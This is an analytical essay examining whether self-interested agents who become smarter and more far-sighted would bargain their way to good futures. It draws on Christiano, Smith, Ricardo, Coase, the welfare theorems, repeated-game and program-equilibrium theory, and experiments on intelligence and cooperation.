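# Whether smarter, better-coordinated self-interested agents would produce good outcomes through trade

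## The argument that self-interest and good bargaining are enough

Trade lets people who care nothing for each other do each other good. The customer wants bread, the baker wants money, and each ends up with something they prefer to what they gave. Because of this, some writers on the long-run future hope that if self-interested people became smarter, more far-sighted and better at making deals, they would bargain their way to a world that is good to live in, without anyone having to aim for it. If they are right, keeping markets, courts and governments in working order matters more than changing what people value.

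In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the computer scientist Paul Christiano compares two rival accounts of how the future could go well. In the first, which we can call the bargaining picture, the people who make the decisions have lives that matter morally and want the best for themselves. They bargain with each other, and because their combined preferences roughly match Christiano's values, the world they build is rich by his standards as well as theirs. In the second, the altruism picture, some future people hold altruistic values broadly like his and use their influence to make the world good. Christiano thought many disagreements about what to do today depended on which picture people took more seriously, but he rarely saw anyone discuss the question properly. People who believe the bargaining picture will want efficient markets, effective governments and people who know what makes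 them happy. Those who believe the altruism picture will worry more about what future people value and whether the altruists among them have the means to act.

Christiano himself grants that self-interest may lead people to make a world that is good for themselves. But he suspects that altruistic preferences create many times more value, enough that altruists would be responsible for most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. Part of his reasoning is that altruists must do at least as much good by their own standard as any other group with the same resources, because they could switch to living selfishly if that did more good. How much more good they do is harder to say, and he describes his answer as mostly "vague hand-waving". It depends on people who do not exist yet, whom the self-interested have little reason to create or to equip for happy lives.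 It also depends on his view that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. Readers who reject that view have much less reason to accept anything like the 1% figure, which is a judgement and was not derived from a model.

Christiano doubts that self-interest and good bargaining are enough, but he is still optimistic because he expects people who care about the distant future to gain influence over time. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Neil Crawford, 2024) disputes that optimism and ends in deep uncertainty. If bargaining succeeds, Christiano expects a mixture of humanity's long-term preferences to produce a future worse than his own values would by a factor of perhaps 10, and probably not 1,000. He therefore agrees with those who think self-interest is enough that good bargaining is valuable, but disagrees with them about whether the bargainers need to care about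 anyone besides themselves.

### From Smith's butcher to coordinated civilisations

An early version of the bargaining argument appears in Adam Smith's chapter *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, from *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith observes that a person in a civilised society needs the help of great multitudes at all times, but a whole life is barely long enough to win the friendship of a few, so he cannot rely on goodwill alone for his dinner. The butcher, the brewer and the baker supply it because doing so pays them, and a sensible customer talks to them about their advantage, never about his own needs. Smith writes that every bargain means "Give me that which I want, and you shall have this which you want".

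Smith did not think self-interest was all a society needed. His earlier book, *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), argues that a society can survive without beneficence, though "not in the most comfortable state", but that widespread injustice would destroy it. Even robbers and murderers, he adds, must refrain from robbing and murdering one another to have any society at all. So the butcher's self-interest feeds the town only if something stops customers from stealing the meat. But a gang whose members don't rob one another can still rob everyone else, a problem Smith perhaps did not intend his example to raise.

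In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz extend the idea to the far future. They ask whether a future in which humanity survives and settles other planets would be good on balance, and they consider the agents with the power to shape that future separately from the powerless beings who might live alongside them. They argue roughly that the powerful agents will have strong tools for getting what they want for themselves, and will harm each other mainly through side effects, and mainly where their civilisation coordinates badly. Compromise and cooperation usually benefit everyone involved, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect these agents to develop good tools for coordination and use them a lot. They add that averting many extinction risks seems to take coordination, so a civilisation that lasted long enough to colonise space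 is probably quite coordinated. They conclude that far more resources will go into raising the welfare of powerful agents than into lowering it.

None of the coordination steps requires agents to care about each other. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that even indifferent agents may split what they would otherwise fight over, because war is expensive, provided they have institutions that can arrange the compromise. But in their example of a self-regarding preference (one that depends on how the agent expects to be affected), one side in a war may want the other side dead purely to win and take its resources, without any hatred. The same motive can lead to trade or to invasion, depending on how much the agent would lose by each.

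The step from "coordination would benefit everyone" to "coordination will happen" seems weakest. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves acknowledge that economic and political structures often produce results that do not match what individuals want, and that these structures overweight the interests of the powerful. They answer that future agents will probably have better tools for settling disagreements. That may be true, but it mostly restates the expectation that the objector doubts. The survival filter is better evidence because it does not rely on that expectation. However, it selects for civilisations that avoided destroying themselves, and a population living under a single conqueror would also pass it.

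Their case also relies on more than self-interest. They assume that powerful agents will be somewhat benevolent towards each other, and they cite the historical rise in most people's welfare, which they credit to altruism as well as better tools and cooperation. Nobody can tell from that record how much self-interest would have achieved alone.

### The basic terms

A café owner wants a band for Friday night. Live music would bring her $300 in extra profit, before she pays the band. The band could earn $120 that evening in a bar across town. Suppose they are all *self-interested agents*, meaning that each gives weight only to how their own life goes, and helps or harms others only as a means or a side effect. They settle on a fee of $200. The owner is now $100 better off than she would be without music, and the band is $80 better off than it would be in the bar. Their *gains from trade*, the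 total by which the parties to a deal are better off than they would be without it, are $180. The gains need not be money. *Gains from trade through compromise* applies the idea to groups that compete for power and hold different values, such as deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems, and people who care about the welfare of the animals in them.

The $120 is the band's *outside option*, which is what a party gets if there is no deal. If the bar raises its offer to $180, the band can turn down any fee below that, even though its music has not improved. *Bargaining power* is whatever lets a party claim a larger share of the gains. It can come from having a good outside option or from being able to worsen the other side's. For example, the band would have more power if it could credibly threaten to play on the pavement outside every night until the owner paid. Forethought's *Convergence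 and Compromise* (2025) makes the general point that the outcome of any bargaining depends sensitively on how much power each party has and on what would happen without an agreement.

*Transaction costs* are the time and money spent finding the band, haggling over the fee and making sure everyone does as they agreed. The owner may also make a *commitment*, which means binding herself in advance to an action so that others can rely on it. For example, she may pay half the fee upfront and give up any right to a refund.

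A tenant who lives above the café would pay $250 for a quiet night. She is a *third party*, someone who is affected by the deal but is not a party to it, and her lost sleep is an *externality*, an effect of a choice or deal on someone who had no say in it. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes someone better off and no one in the stated group worse off. The concert is a Pareto improvement for the owner and the band, but not for a group that also includes the tenant, whose $250 loss exceeds the other two's combined gain of $180. A claim that a deal "makes everyone better off" therefore means little unless it specifies which people it covers.

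The tenant can pay the owner $110 and the band $90 to call off the concert. If the band then plays in the bar instead, the owner and the band each end up $10 better off than with the concert, and she ends up $50 better off. This adds $70 in gains, so the deal works as long as transaction costs stay below $70. She is still $200 worse off than if nobody had thought of a concert. And if the only one home upstairs is a dog terrified by the noise, nobody will offer to pay for the concert to be called off.

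### The premises

Neither Christiano nor Brauner and Grosse-Holz set the argument out step by step, but it comes to something like this:

1. Deals benefit those who make them.
2. Smarter and more far-sighted agents find more of the deals that would benefit them, and keep more of the deals they make.
3. Those who make the deals are those whose welfare matters.

Conclusion: the outcome is good.

Force and threats are a problem for premise 1. Someone who understands their own interests will not accept a deal that leaves them worse off than refusing would. But a traveller who gives a robber his purse to save his life also does better than if he had refused, though far worse than if the robber had never threatened him. Deals reliably benefit people only when nobody has first made refusal worse. An agent strong enough to take what it wants may not make a deal at all.

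Any defence of premise 2 has to address the ways capable bargainers fail. Each side can misrepresent the least it would accept. They can argue over how to divide the gains until there are none left, or lack any way to make promises the other can trust. More intelligence would prevent some of these failures, but smarter agents could still bluff. Intelligence may also make coercion easier, in which case agents could get better at both trading and robbing each other, and the premise would be true but give little reason to expect good outcomes.

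Premise 3 faces the largest group of objections. Firms that collude to raise prices all benefit from the deal, but their customers pay more. Some beings whose welfare counts morally, such as farmed animals and people not yet born, cannot make offers, refuse deals or retaliate. Smith noted in passing that animals cannot bargain. Nobody ever saw a dog exchange one bone for another, he wrote, and a spaniel that wants food from its master can only court his favour.

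The argument also needs a stronger premise, that everyone who matters has a say in every deal that affects them. Taking part in some deals is not enough, because a party to one deal is a third party to many others. The tenant over the café buys and sells as competently as anyone, but she had no say in this particular bargain. Better deal-making would help people like her, since lower transaction costs would let them into more of the negotiations that affect them. It would not help the dog unless some person cared enough to bargain on its behalf, and then the argument would no longer rely on self-interest alone.

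One could give up premise 3 and look for another reason to expect those outside the bargain to do well. *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* sketches one. People are generally lazy and not evil, so suffering should persist only where it saves them effort. The most efficient solutions to problems do not seem to involve suffering, so technological progress should leave it behind. This argument does not involve bargaining. It depends on a guess about which methods will be most efficient, and that guess could easily be right for some uses of animals and wrong for others.

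### Three meanings of a good outcome

The word "good" in the conclusion can mean at least three things, and the argument is much more convincing for some than for others.

A good outcome may mean one that is *better than today*. Material wealth gives optimists a strong precedent for this. Forethought observes that very few people in history have tried to enrich the whole world, and most who sought wealth wanted it for themselves and those close to them, yet humanity is vastly richer than it was a few centuries ago. An outcome can be better than today even if many negotiations fail, provided that enough of them succeed. It can also be better when judged by the total or the average while some group is much worse off.

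*Good for everyone affected* is more demanding because it requires that life go well for every being the deals affect, including those with no say in them. The argument then depends almost entirely on premise 3, and one excluded group is enough to make the claim false, however well the bargainers live.

On the most ambitious reading, a good outcome is one close to the best possible. Forethought thinks that a world driven by self-interest could become "staggeringly better than the world today" and still be only a fraction as good as it could be. Its main argument is that if only a narrow range of futures comes near the best, it would be a strange coincidence for people to land in that range when none of them is aiming for it, unless something explains why. Self-interested people could bring about such a future, but someone would have to pay them to pursue it.

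Forethought considers how self-interest might lead to good outcomes. If total welfare is all that matters, and goodness is a property of experiences that people come to recognise by having them, then people pursuing their own good might converge on the most valuable experiences without any moral motive. Forethought sees some merit in these views but does not think anyone should be confident in them. Even if they are true, the best experiences may be open only to minds so alien that people seeking their own good could never have them. People can also be wrong about what is good for them, or not want it. And some things, perhaps the beauty of nature, may have value without being good for anyone.

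The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. He later moved closer to 10%, then settled on 5–10%. These estimates are his judgement, and he assumes that some people will aim at the good and trade with the rest, so they are presumably higher than they would be for self-interest alone.

Christiano's 1% claim is also about how much of the possible value people achieve. It is consistent with Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who conclude only that powerful agents' total welfare will be positive. A civilisation of prosperous, well-coordinated, self-interested agents could give its members good lives and still fail to create most of the value that Christiano expects from altruists.

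## How exchange makes self-interested agents benefit each other

Economists have spent two centuries working out when deals benefit those who make them. Some of their results are surprisingly strong, and none depends on the parties' goodwill. But each holds only under certain conditions, and in the most general ones, "benefit" has a narrow meaning.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

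People can have reason to trade even with a neighbour who is worse than they are at everything. In *The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), David Ricardo imagined two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is a fifth better than the other at making hats and a third better at making shoes. Ricardo thought both would benefit if the better man made the shoes and the other made the hats.

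For example, Ruth can make 120 hats or 120 pairs of shoes in a year, or any mix in between. Ben can make 100 hats or 90 pairs. Without trade, each spends half the year on hats and half on shoes. If they trade, Ben makes only hats and gives Ruth 50 of them for 48 pairs of shoes.

| | Without trade | Makes, with trade | Has, after trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60 hats, 60 pairs | 10 hats, 110 pairs | 60 hats, 62 pairs |
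| Ben | 50 hats, 45 pairs | 100 hats | 50 hats, 48 pairs |
| Total | 110 hats, 105 pairs | 110 hats, 110 pairs | 110 hats, 110 pairs |

Ruth and Ben make five more pairs of shoes without working harder or faster, because they give up different amounts of one good to make the other. To make a pair of shoes, Ruth gives up one hat, while Ben gives up 1.11 hats. To make a hat, Ruth gives up one pair of shoes, while Ben gives up 0.9 of a pair. A person has a *comparative advantage* in a good if they give up less of the other good to make it than the other person does, so Ruth has one in shoes and Ben has one in hats. Ruth is better than Ben at both crafts, but she cannot have a comparative advantage in both, because giving up fewer hats per pair of shoes means giving up more shoes per hat.

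Any price between 45 and 50 pairs for Ben's 50 hats would leave both better off, and where they settle in that range depends on their bargaining power. The gains are small because their opportunity costs are so similar. If Ruth were 20% better at both crafts, there would be no gains. Econlib's *David Ricardo* has an example with a much bigger difference: Richland gives up three loaves of bread to make a bottle of wine, while Poorland gives up only half a loaf. If they swap wine and bread one for one, Richland saves two loaves on every bottle and Poorland gains half a loaf.

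Ricardo's better-known example uses countries instead of craftsmen. Making the cloth takes 100 men a year in England or 90 in Portugal, and making the wine takes 120 in England or 80 in Portugal. Morales Meoqui, following Ruffin, interprets these numbers as the labour needed to produce the amounts that the two countries trade. On that reading, England uses the work of 100 men to get wine that would have taken 120 men to make at home, and Portugal uses the work of 80 men to get cloth that would have taken 90.

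Trade may benefit England as a whole but hurt some English people, such as the men who would have made the wine. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor defended the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's old restrictions on imported grain, by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead (*Welfare Economics*, The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, 1987). But his argument did not require the winners to pay anything, and self-interested winners would not pay voluntarily.

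Because of comparative advantage, a less capable agent can still have something to offer a far more capable one. If Ruth became a hundred times faster at both crafts, she would still give up 50 pairs of shoes to make 50 hats, and she would still save two pairs by buying the hats from Ben. But with a 2,000-hour working year, she would now make six pairs an hour, so in half an hour of haggling she would lose more than she saved. The gains from trade between very unequal agents may therefore exist and still be too small to cover the transaction costs. Ben is also sure to do no worse than he did alone only if he keeps his tools and can still afford materials, and Ruth might outbid him for both.

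The example also assumes that each side keeps what it makes and that neither can take from the other. If Ruth could take all 100 of Ben's hats, she would save 100 pairs' worth of work, whereas the trade saves her two. The trade between England and Portugal did not meet this assumption. Watson (2015), in *Following in John Methuen's Early Eighteenth-Century Footsteps*, describes its history as one of gunboat diplomacy, a grab for a larger share of the slave trade, and the forced appropriation of Brazilian gold that slaves had mined. He argues that Ricardo must have known the supposedly free trade favoured the English by design. Ricardo's arithmetic is still correct for two producers who are each free to refuse, but the exchange of wine for cloth does not show that both countries were free to refuse.

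### What competitive markets achieve

Two people can find their gains from trade by talking. Millions of people have too many possible deals for anyone to list, but the *first welfare theorem* shows that, under certain conditions, prices will lead them to an outcome where no gains from trade remain.

The theorem is about a *competitive equilibrium*. This is a situation in which everyone buys the goods they like best out of those they can afford, every firm makes as much profit as it can, and prices have adjusted until supply equals demand in every market. According to the theorem, any such equilibrium is *Pareto efficient*, which means that no feasible change would be a Pareto improvement for the people in that economy. It needs four conditions:

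- Markets are complete, so people can trade everything they care about. This includes goods that they will receive only in certain circumstances, such as a payment if the harvest fails. The HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, credits Kenneth Arrow with showing in 1953 that a full set of such markets would allocate risk optimally.
- There are no externalities.
- Everyone is a price-taker, meaning that nobody is big enough to shift prices by buying or selling more, or tries to.
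- Preferences are non-satiated. Whatever people have, there is always some small change to it that they would like better.

An example with two villagers, Ruth and Ben, shows why the theorem holds. Each has $500, and all the goods in the village are worth $1,000 at the going prices. Someone proposes a different allocation that would make Ruth better off and Ben no worse off. Ruth's new goods must cost more than $500, for example $510, because otherwise she would have bought them already. Ben's new goods must cost at least $500. If they cost $490, he could have bought them and spent the other $10 on a small improvement, which would have left him better off than he is now. This step is the reason for the fourth condition. The proposal therefore needs at least $1,010 worth of goods, but the village has only $1,000 worth. Producing a different mix of goods would not help, because the firms already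 make the mix that is worth most at those prices.

This result is powerful because, as The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics puts it, people who made economic decisions by throwing darts would have zero chance of hitting an efficient outcome. The theorem also requires traders to know only the prices and what they themselves want. If all four conditions held, nobody would need to bargain, so cleverer bargainers could improve little. Intelligence matters to the bargaining argument mainly because the conditions often fail.

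The theorem assumes, among other things, that people are self-interested. The dictionary states the theorem for "selfish price takers" and notes that it no longer holds if one person's welfare depends on what another consumes. Someone who suffers from seeing a neighbour go hungry bears an externality, as does someone who breathes a neighbour's smoke. If two rich people would each like the hungry man to eat, each may wait for the other to pay.

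The proof fails when something people want isn't for sale, or when a buyer or seller can influence its price. A monopolist breaks the third condition by selling less to keep the price up, so some customers go without a product even though they would pay more than it costs to make. A villager who wants clean air may not be able to buy it in a shop, but he may still be able to make a deal with the polluter.

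### Bargaining over a nuisance

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that a factory's smoke harms its neighbours but stopping the smoke harms the factory, so the problem is to avoid the more serious harm. If bargaining cost nothing, he argued, the two sides would do this themselves. He was objecting to the view, then held by most economists, that the factory should be taxed, made to pay for the damage or kept out of residential areas.

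He begins with a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a farmer's land. The first steer destroys one ton of crops a year, the second another two tons and the third another three, and crops sell for $1 a ton. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, the third steer costs him $3. If he does not have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two steers, and he gives up that money if he keeps the third. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it brings in at least $3 more than his other costs, so the herd is the same size under both laws.

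Economists now call the general claim the *Coase theorem*: if the parties have clear rights and no transaction costs, they will bargain to the efficient outcome, whoever holds the right. Rights must be clear because people cannot sell or give up a right until they know who has it.

The law does decide who pays. In an English case that Coase discusses, a doctor built a consulting room against a confectioner's kitchen and then found that the noise of the machinery kept him from hearing his patients' chests. Coase gives no figures, so suppose the machinery earns the confectioner £300 a year and costs the doctor £200.

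If the doctor has a right to quiet, as the court decided, the confectioner can offer him £250 to put up with the noise. Each of them is then £50 better off than in a year when the machinery stands idle. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, the doctor would pay at most £200 to stop him, which is less than the £300 the confectioner would lose by stopping. The machinery runs without any payment, so the confectioner is £300 better off than if it stood idle and the doctor is £200 worse off. The combined gain is £100 in both cases, but holding the right is worth £250 to the doctor, more than the noise costs him.

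If the machinery earns only £100, it will stop no matter who has the right. The doctor, if he has it, refuses any offer the confectioner can afford, and if the confectioner has it, the doctor pays him perhaps £150 to stop. They may also find a solution cheaper than either tolerating the noise or stopping the machinery. If the machinery earns £300 and an £80 wall would deaden the sound, they will build the wall under either rule and care only about who pays for it.

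Coase admits that both sides have a reason to manoeuvre before they settle. A cattle-raiser who is not liable for damage might enlarge his herd so that the farmer pays him more to shrink it. If he is liable, the farmer might plant a strip of land where a crop worth $10 costs $11 to grow, to make the cattle-raiser pay him to stop. Coase treats these manoeuvres as preliminaries that do not affect how people use the land in the long run. That seems right if a deal is certain. But if the talks fail, the farmer has a bigger herd trampling his crops and the cattle-raiser has cattle he never wanted. Even if they succeed, one neighbour has created a harm so that the other would pay him to remove it.

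The claim that the outcome is the same whoever holds the right also does not always hold. Coase's parties are businesses, and he measures the harm to each by its lost income. A poor family next to a smoky factory might be able to pay only £50 a year to stop the smoke, yet turn down £500 if the law gave them the right to clean air and the factory asked to buy it. If smoking is worth £200 to the factory, it will smoke if it holds the right and stop if the family does. Both outcomes are efficient, because neither leaves a further deal that both sides would accept.

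Real bargaining also costs money. If the doctor has the right to quiet and lawyers would charge £120 to arrange a deal that creates £100 in gains, the confectioner will shut down his machinery even though it earns more than it costs the doctor. Coase argued that judges decided how people would use the land, as they thought they did, only where a new bargain would cost more than it gained. That must be common when a factory's smoke reaches thousands of homes. The parties may also fail to agree even when the gains from a deal would easily cover its costs.

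### What efficiency leaves out

Suppose Ruth owns everything in the village and Ben owns nothing. If she cares only about herself and always wants more, this allocation is Pareto efficient, because giving Ben anything would leave her worse off. Bargaining won't help Ben unless he has something to sell her.

The economist DeLong, in *Comparative Advantage: The Advantage of the Comparatively Powerful*, describes the market as a machine for satisfying the wealthy. He points out that a market in effect maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. Each person's weight grows in proportion to their wealth, or perhaps to its cube, depending on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. By his formulas, someone with a hundred times another person's wealth would count for a hundred times as much, or a million times as much.

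Economists' standard reply to this is the *second welfare theorem*, which says that, under stricter conditions, a society can reach almost any efficient outcome by first redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. So we need not choose between fairness and markets. But someone has to redistribute the wealth. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics assigns this task to "an enlightened sovereign", whom a self-interested Ruth has no reason to appoint.

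An efficient outcome need not come from trade. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) modelled an economy in which the strong take what they want from the weak, and showed that several standard results about competitive markets still hold. The outcome can be Pareto efficient if the weak give way without a fight and each person can use only a limited amount, so an arrangement's efficiency does not show that anyone agreed to it.

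What people prefer can also differ from what is good for them. By the theorems' measure, people are better off when they get more of what they would choose. If Ben spends his earnings on a drug that ruins his health and would choose to do so again, he counts as better off. According to the New Palgrave entry, one of the most common objections to the first theorem is that advertising creates consumers' preferences. If it does, a firm can count as benefiting people by making them want its product and then selling it to them.

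Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, explain that defenders of standard theory ask whom you would trust to judge your needs better than you do. The theory does not treat preferences as verified facts about human happiness. The defenders' question gives a good reason to let people make their own choices, but it is not evidence that those choices make them happy. Sugden (2017), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, defends competitive markets without assuming that people's choices reveal coherent preferences, by showing that these markets satisfy a standard based on the opportunities they give people. This may be a better defence of markets, but it gives less support to the bargaining argument, whose conclusion is that people's lives will go well.

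Being smarter and more capable would not necessarily close this gap. Forethought notes that most theories of what makes a life good agree about the improvements people can make today, such as better health, but disagree more as people become able to shape their lives more precisely. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might be unvarying bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, and would look very different from one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. If such powerful agents pursue the wrong kind of life, each successful trade could take them further from what is good for them.

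Finally, these results cover only those who own something or hold a right. The miners whose gold helped pay for England's trade with Portugal were capable of bargaining, but the law treated them as property. Animals cannot bargain at all. Coase borrows an example in which pollution kills the fish in a stream, and asks whether the fish are worth more to people than what the polluter produces. The steers in his main example also matter for their value to people, and the farmer and the cattle-raiser settle how many there will be by weighing the value of the meat against that of the crops.

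## What intelligence and foresight add to cooperation

When Ruth and Ben swapped 48 pairs of shoes for 50 hats, both kept their side of the deal. Suppose that they live in different towns, that no court will hear their complaints, and that each has to post a parcel before the other's arrives. Either could send a box of rags instead. They can easily find this deal, but keeping it is harder because each would do better this year by cheating. Premise 2 of the bargaining argument is that smarter and more far-sighted agents would keep such deals.

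### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call this situation a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each player either cooperates (here, by posting good wares) or defects (by posting rags), without knowing what the other will do. Suppose the payoffs are these:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth cooperates | 3 each | Ruth 0, Ben 5 |
| Ruth defects | Ruth 5, Ben 0 | 1 each |

By convention, T is the temptation to cheat a cooperator (5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), and P is the punishment when both defect (1). The cheated player gets 0. If Ben cooperates, Ruth gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She does better by defecting whatever Ben does, and so does he. They therefore get 1 each when they could have had 3. Intelligence alone doesn't help self-interested agents here, and might only make them quicker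 to see that they should defect.

### The threat of retaliation

Their prospects improve if they trade every year. Ruth can then follow a rule called *grim trigger*, sending good shoes until Ben cheats and rags forever after. Suppose Ben follows the same rule, and let δ (delta) be the weight Ruth gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. It combines how likely they are to trade again with how much she cares about next year's income.

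If Ruth always cooperates, she gets R every year, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ). If she cheats now, she gets T once and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ). So cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives R ≥ T − δT + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5. At 0.5, cooperating and cheating are each worth 6 to Ruth. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating 14, while at 0.3, cooperating is worth 4.3 and cheating 5.4. She faces the same calculation every year, so if cheating isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later. The threat is also credible, because once one of them sends only rags, the other does best by sending rags too.

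Patience can therefore partly replace goodwill. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Ben will still be in business next year. If Ruth cares 60% as much about next year's income as about this year's, her δ is 0.48 and she cheats. If she cares 90% as much, her δ is 0.72 and she deals honestly, though she likes Ben no better. But even a perfectly patient Ruth would cheat if Ben had only a 40% chance of staying in business. More powerful agents may also face bigger temptations. If a single betrayal could bring Ruth 20 and ruin Ben, the threshold would rise to 17/19, or about 0.89.

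Looking ahead can even destroy cooperation. If two traders know that they will trade for exactly ten years, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the tenth. Since both will cheat in the tenth year, neither has a reason to be honest in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. A short-sighted pair might trade honestly for years before noticing this. Experimenters usually avoid the problem by letting chance decide, after each round, whether the game continues.

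### Why patience also supports bad deals

According to what economists call the *folk theorem*, players who are patient enough can use the threat of retaliation to sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the others could limit them to. Ruth and Ben can each secure 1 a year by defecting, so almost any pattern of trade that gives them both an average above 1 a year can last.

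That includes some very unfair patterns. Suppose Ruth will send rags every second year, expects good hats every year, and will send only rags if Ben ever fails to deliver. She averages 4 a year and he averages 1.5. Their total is 5.5 a year, down from 6 under fair trade, so the arrangement is wasteful as well as unfair. But if Ben's δ is 0.9, he does best to accept it. In a year when Ruth is honest, going along is worth 15.8 to him, and cheating her is worth 14. If his δ were 0.8, he would cheat her and the arrangement would collapse. Ben needs a δ of about 0.84 or more to keep to this arrangement, whereas fair trade requires only 0.5, so the unfair arrangement requires more patience.

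Ruth and Ben may also never start trading. If each expects the other to send rags every year, neither gains by sending anything better, however patient they are. Foresight makes good outcomes possible but does not guarantee them.

Laboratory evidence gives some hope about which outcome people pick. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) studied groups of students playing repeated games. Their 2017 working version notes that players typically settle on outcomes that are simple, roughly equal and as efficient as the threat of retaliation allows. But players in such experiments usually hold equal positions, so it is less clear that Ruth would settle for equal shares if she had a much better outside option than Ben.

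People also do not have to work any of this out. The game theorist Robert Aumann said in his Nobel lecture that game theory can explain revenge and generosity even though people do not choose them out of calculated self-interest. He argued that, over millennia, people have evolved norms of behaviour that mostly succeed. If he is right, some of the cooperation we see owes little to foresight, and cleverer agents would add less to it than we would expect from the theory.

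### Agents that can read each other's decisions

Ruth and Ben could cooperate even in a single exchange if each could see how the other would decide. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes players who let computer programs decide for them, where each program can read the other. Both players submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

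If both submit it, the texts match and both cooperate, which gives them 3 each. If only Ben submits it, the texts differ, his program defects, and Ruth gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the basic idea to an earlier article by Howard (1988).

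The program is a conditional commitment. If Ruth had committed to cooperate unconditionally, Ben would have sent rags. Because the program lets her punish cheating in the same round, neither of them needs patience or a second year of trade.

Tennenholtz also proved a counterpart to the folk theorem. Players can reach any feasible outcome this way, as long as each gets at least the payoff the others could hold them to. For example, Ruth could submit a program in which, if the texts match, Ben always sends good hats and she tosses a coin to decide between shoes and rags. Ben would get 1.5 on average by submitting the same program, and at most 1 by submitting any other. Being able to commit does not determine who gets what, and agents who can commit to cooperate can also commit to threats. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* finds that a folk theorem still holds when players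 lose some payoff for every moment their programs spend computing.

Two programs that cooperate only when their texts match would defect against each other over a single stray space. A program that could work out what the other would do could ignore such differences, but this is difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it, and the organisers of a later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a basic library of only eight programs and determines what each pair would do through formal proofs, written partly by hand and partly by a language model.

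Intelligence should help here. According to *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models can already write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it. But Ben also needs to know that the program Ruth shows him is the one that will make her decision. Intelligence could help him check this or just as easily help her fool him.

### Whether more intelligent people cooperate more

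Proto and colleagues tested whether intelligence helps people cooperate. Students first took Raven's matrices, an intelligence test. Two days later, the researchers sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring sessions without telling them how they had been sorted. The students then spent 45 minutes playing repeated games, each against a new anonymous partner. Across all versions of the experiment, 792 people took part.

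In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 48 points each and two defectors got 25 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After every round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing. Both groups cooperated at similar rates in the first few games. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring sessions and stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring ones.

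The main difference between the groups was that people in the lower-scoring sessions more often defected just after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points but put future rounds at risk. Proto and colleagues liken this to *goal neglect*, in which people know they should follow a rule, and can even state it, but fail to apply it. The higher scorers do not seem to have been simply nicer. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups were equally likely to say they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. After a partner defected, higher scorers were, if anything, more likely to retaliate.

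They checked this explanation with three other games:

- In one, players could earn 48 points each by compromising, but either could get 52 by breaking the compromise. Here again there was a short-run temptation, and the higher-scoring groups compromised more often.
- In the *stag hunt*, two people who hunt together get 48 points each, while anyone who breaks off to hunt alone gets 25. Nobody gains by leaving a successful hunt, and both groups soon cooperated and kept doing so.
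- In the *battle of the sexes*, players must coordinate on one of two outcomes. Each outcome gives 48 points to one player and 25 to the other, and they get nothing if they fail to coordinate. The best fair solution is to take turns. Higher-scoring groups found it slightly faster, but once they were taking turns, both groups kept to it equally well.

Intelligence therefore mattered most where players had to turn down a gain now to protect a bigger one later. This supports a narrower version of premise 2, because being able to keep a deal mattered more than being able to find one.

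Even intelligent players often failed to cooperate when the chance of another round fell to 50%. Apart from one unusual session, cooperation was low in both groups. With these payoffs, players who expect each other to use grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least (50−48)/(50−25) = 0.08, far below 0.5. But a player who does not know whether a new partner uses grim trigger or always defects risks 13 points by cooperating in the first round, the difference between 12 and 25. If the chance of another round is 75%, the risk is worth taking as long as at least 16% of partners use grim trigger. At 50%, at least 38% of them must. So even a patient agent may not start cooperating if it doubts that enough partners will do the same.

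The effects of higher scorers on other players also give some support to the bargaining argument. When the researchers mixed higher and lower scorers in the same sessions, cooperation grew in both groups, perhaps because the higher scorers taught the others that cheating would not benefit them. Cooperation was about 14% lower in the lower-scoring sessions than in the mixed ones, which reduced players' earnings by about 3.5 points a round. In the mixed sessions, the two groups' payoffs converged by the end, which Proto and colleagues take as evidence against the idea that smarter players gain at the others' expense. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism, also raised cooperation, but its effect faded while that of intelligence lasted.

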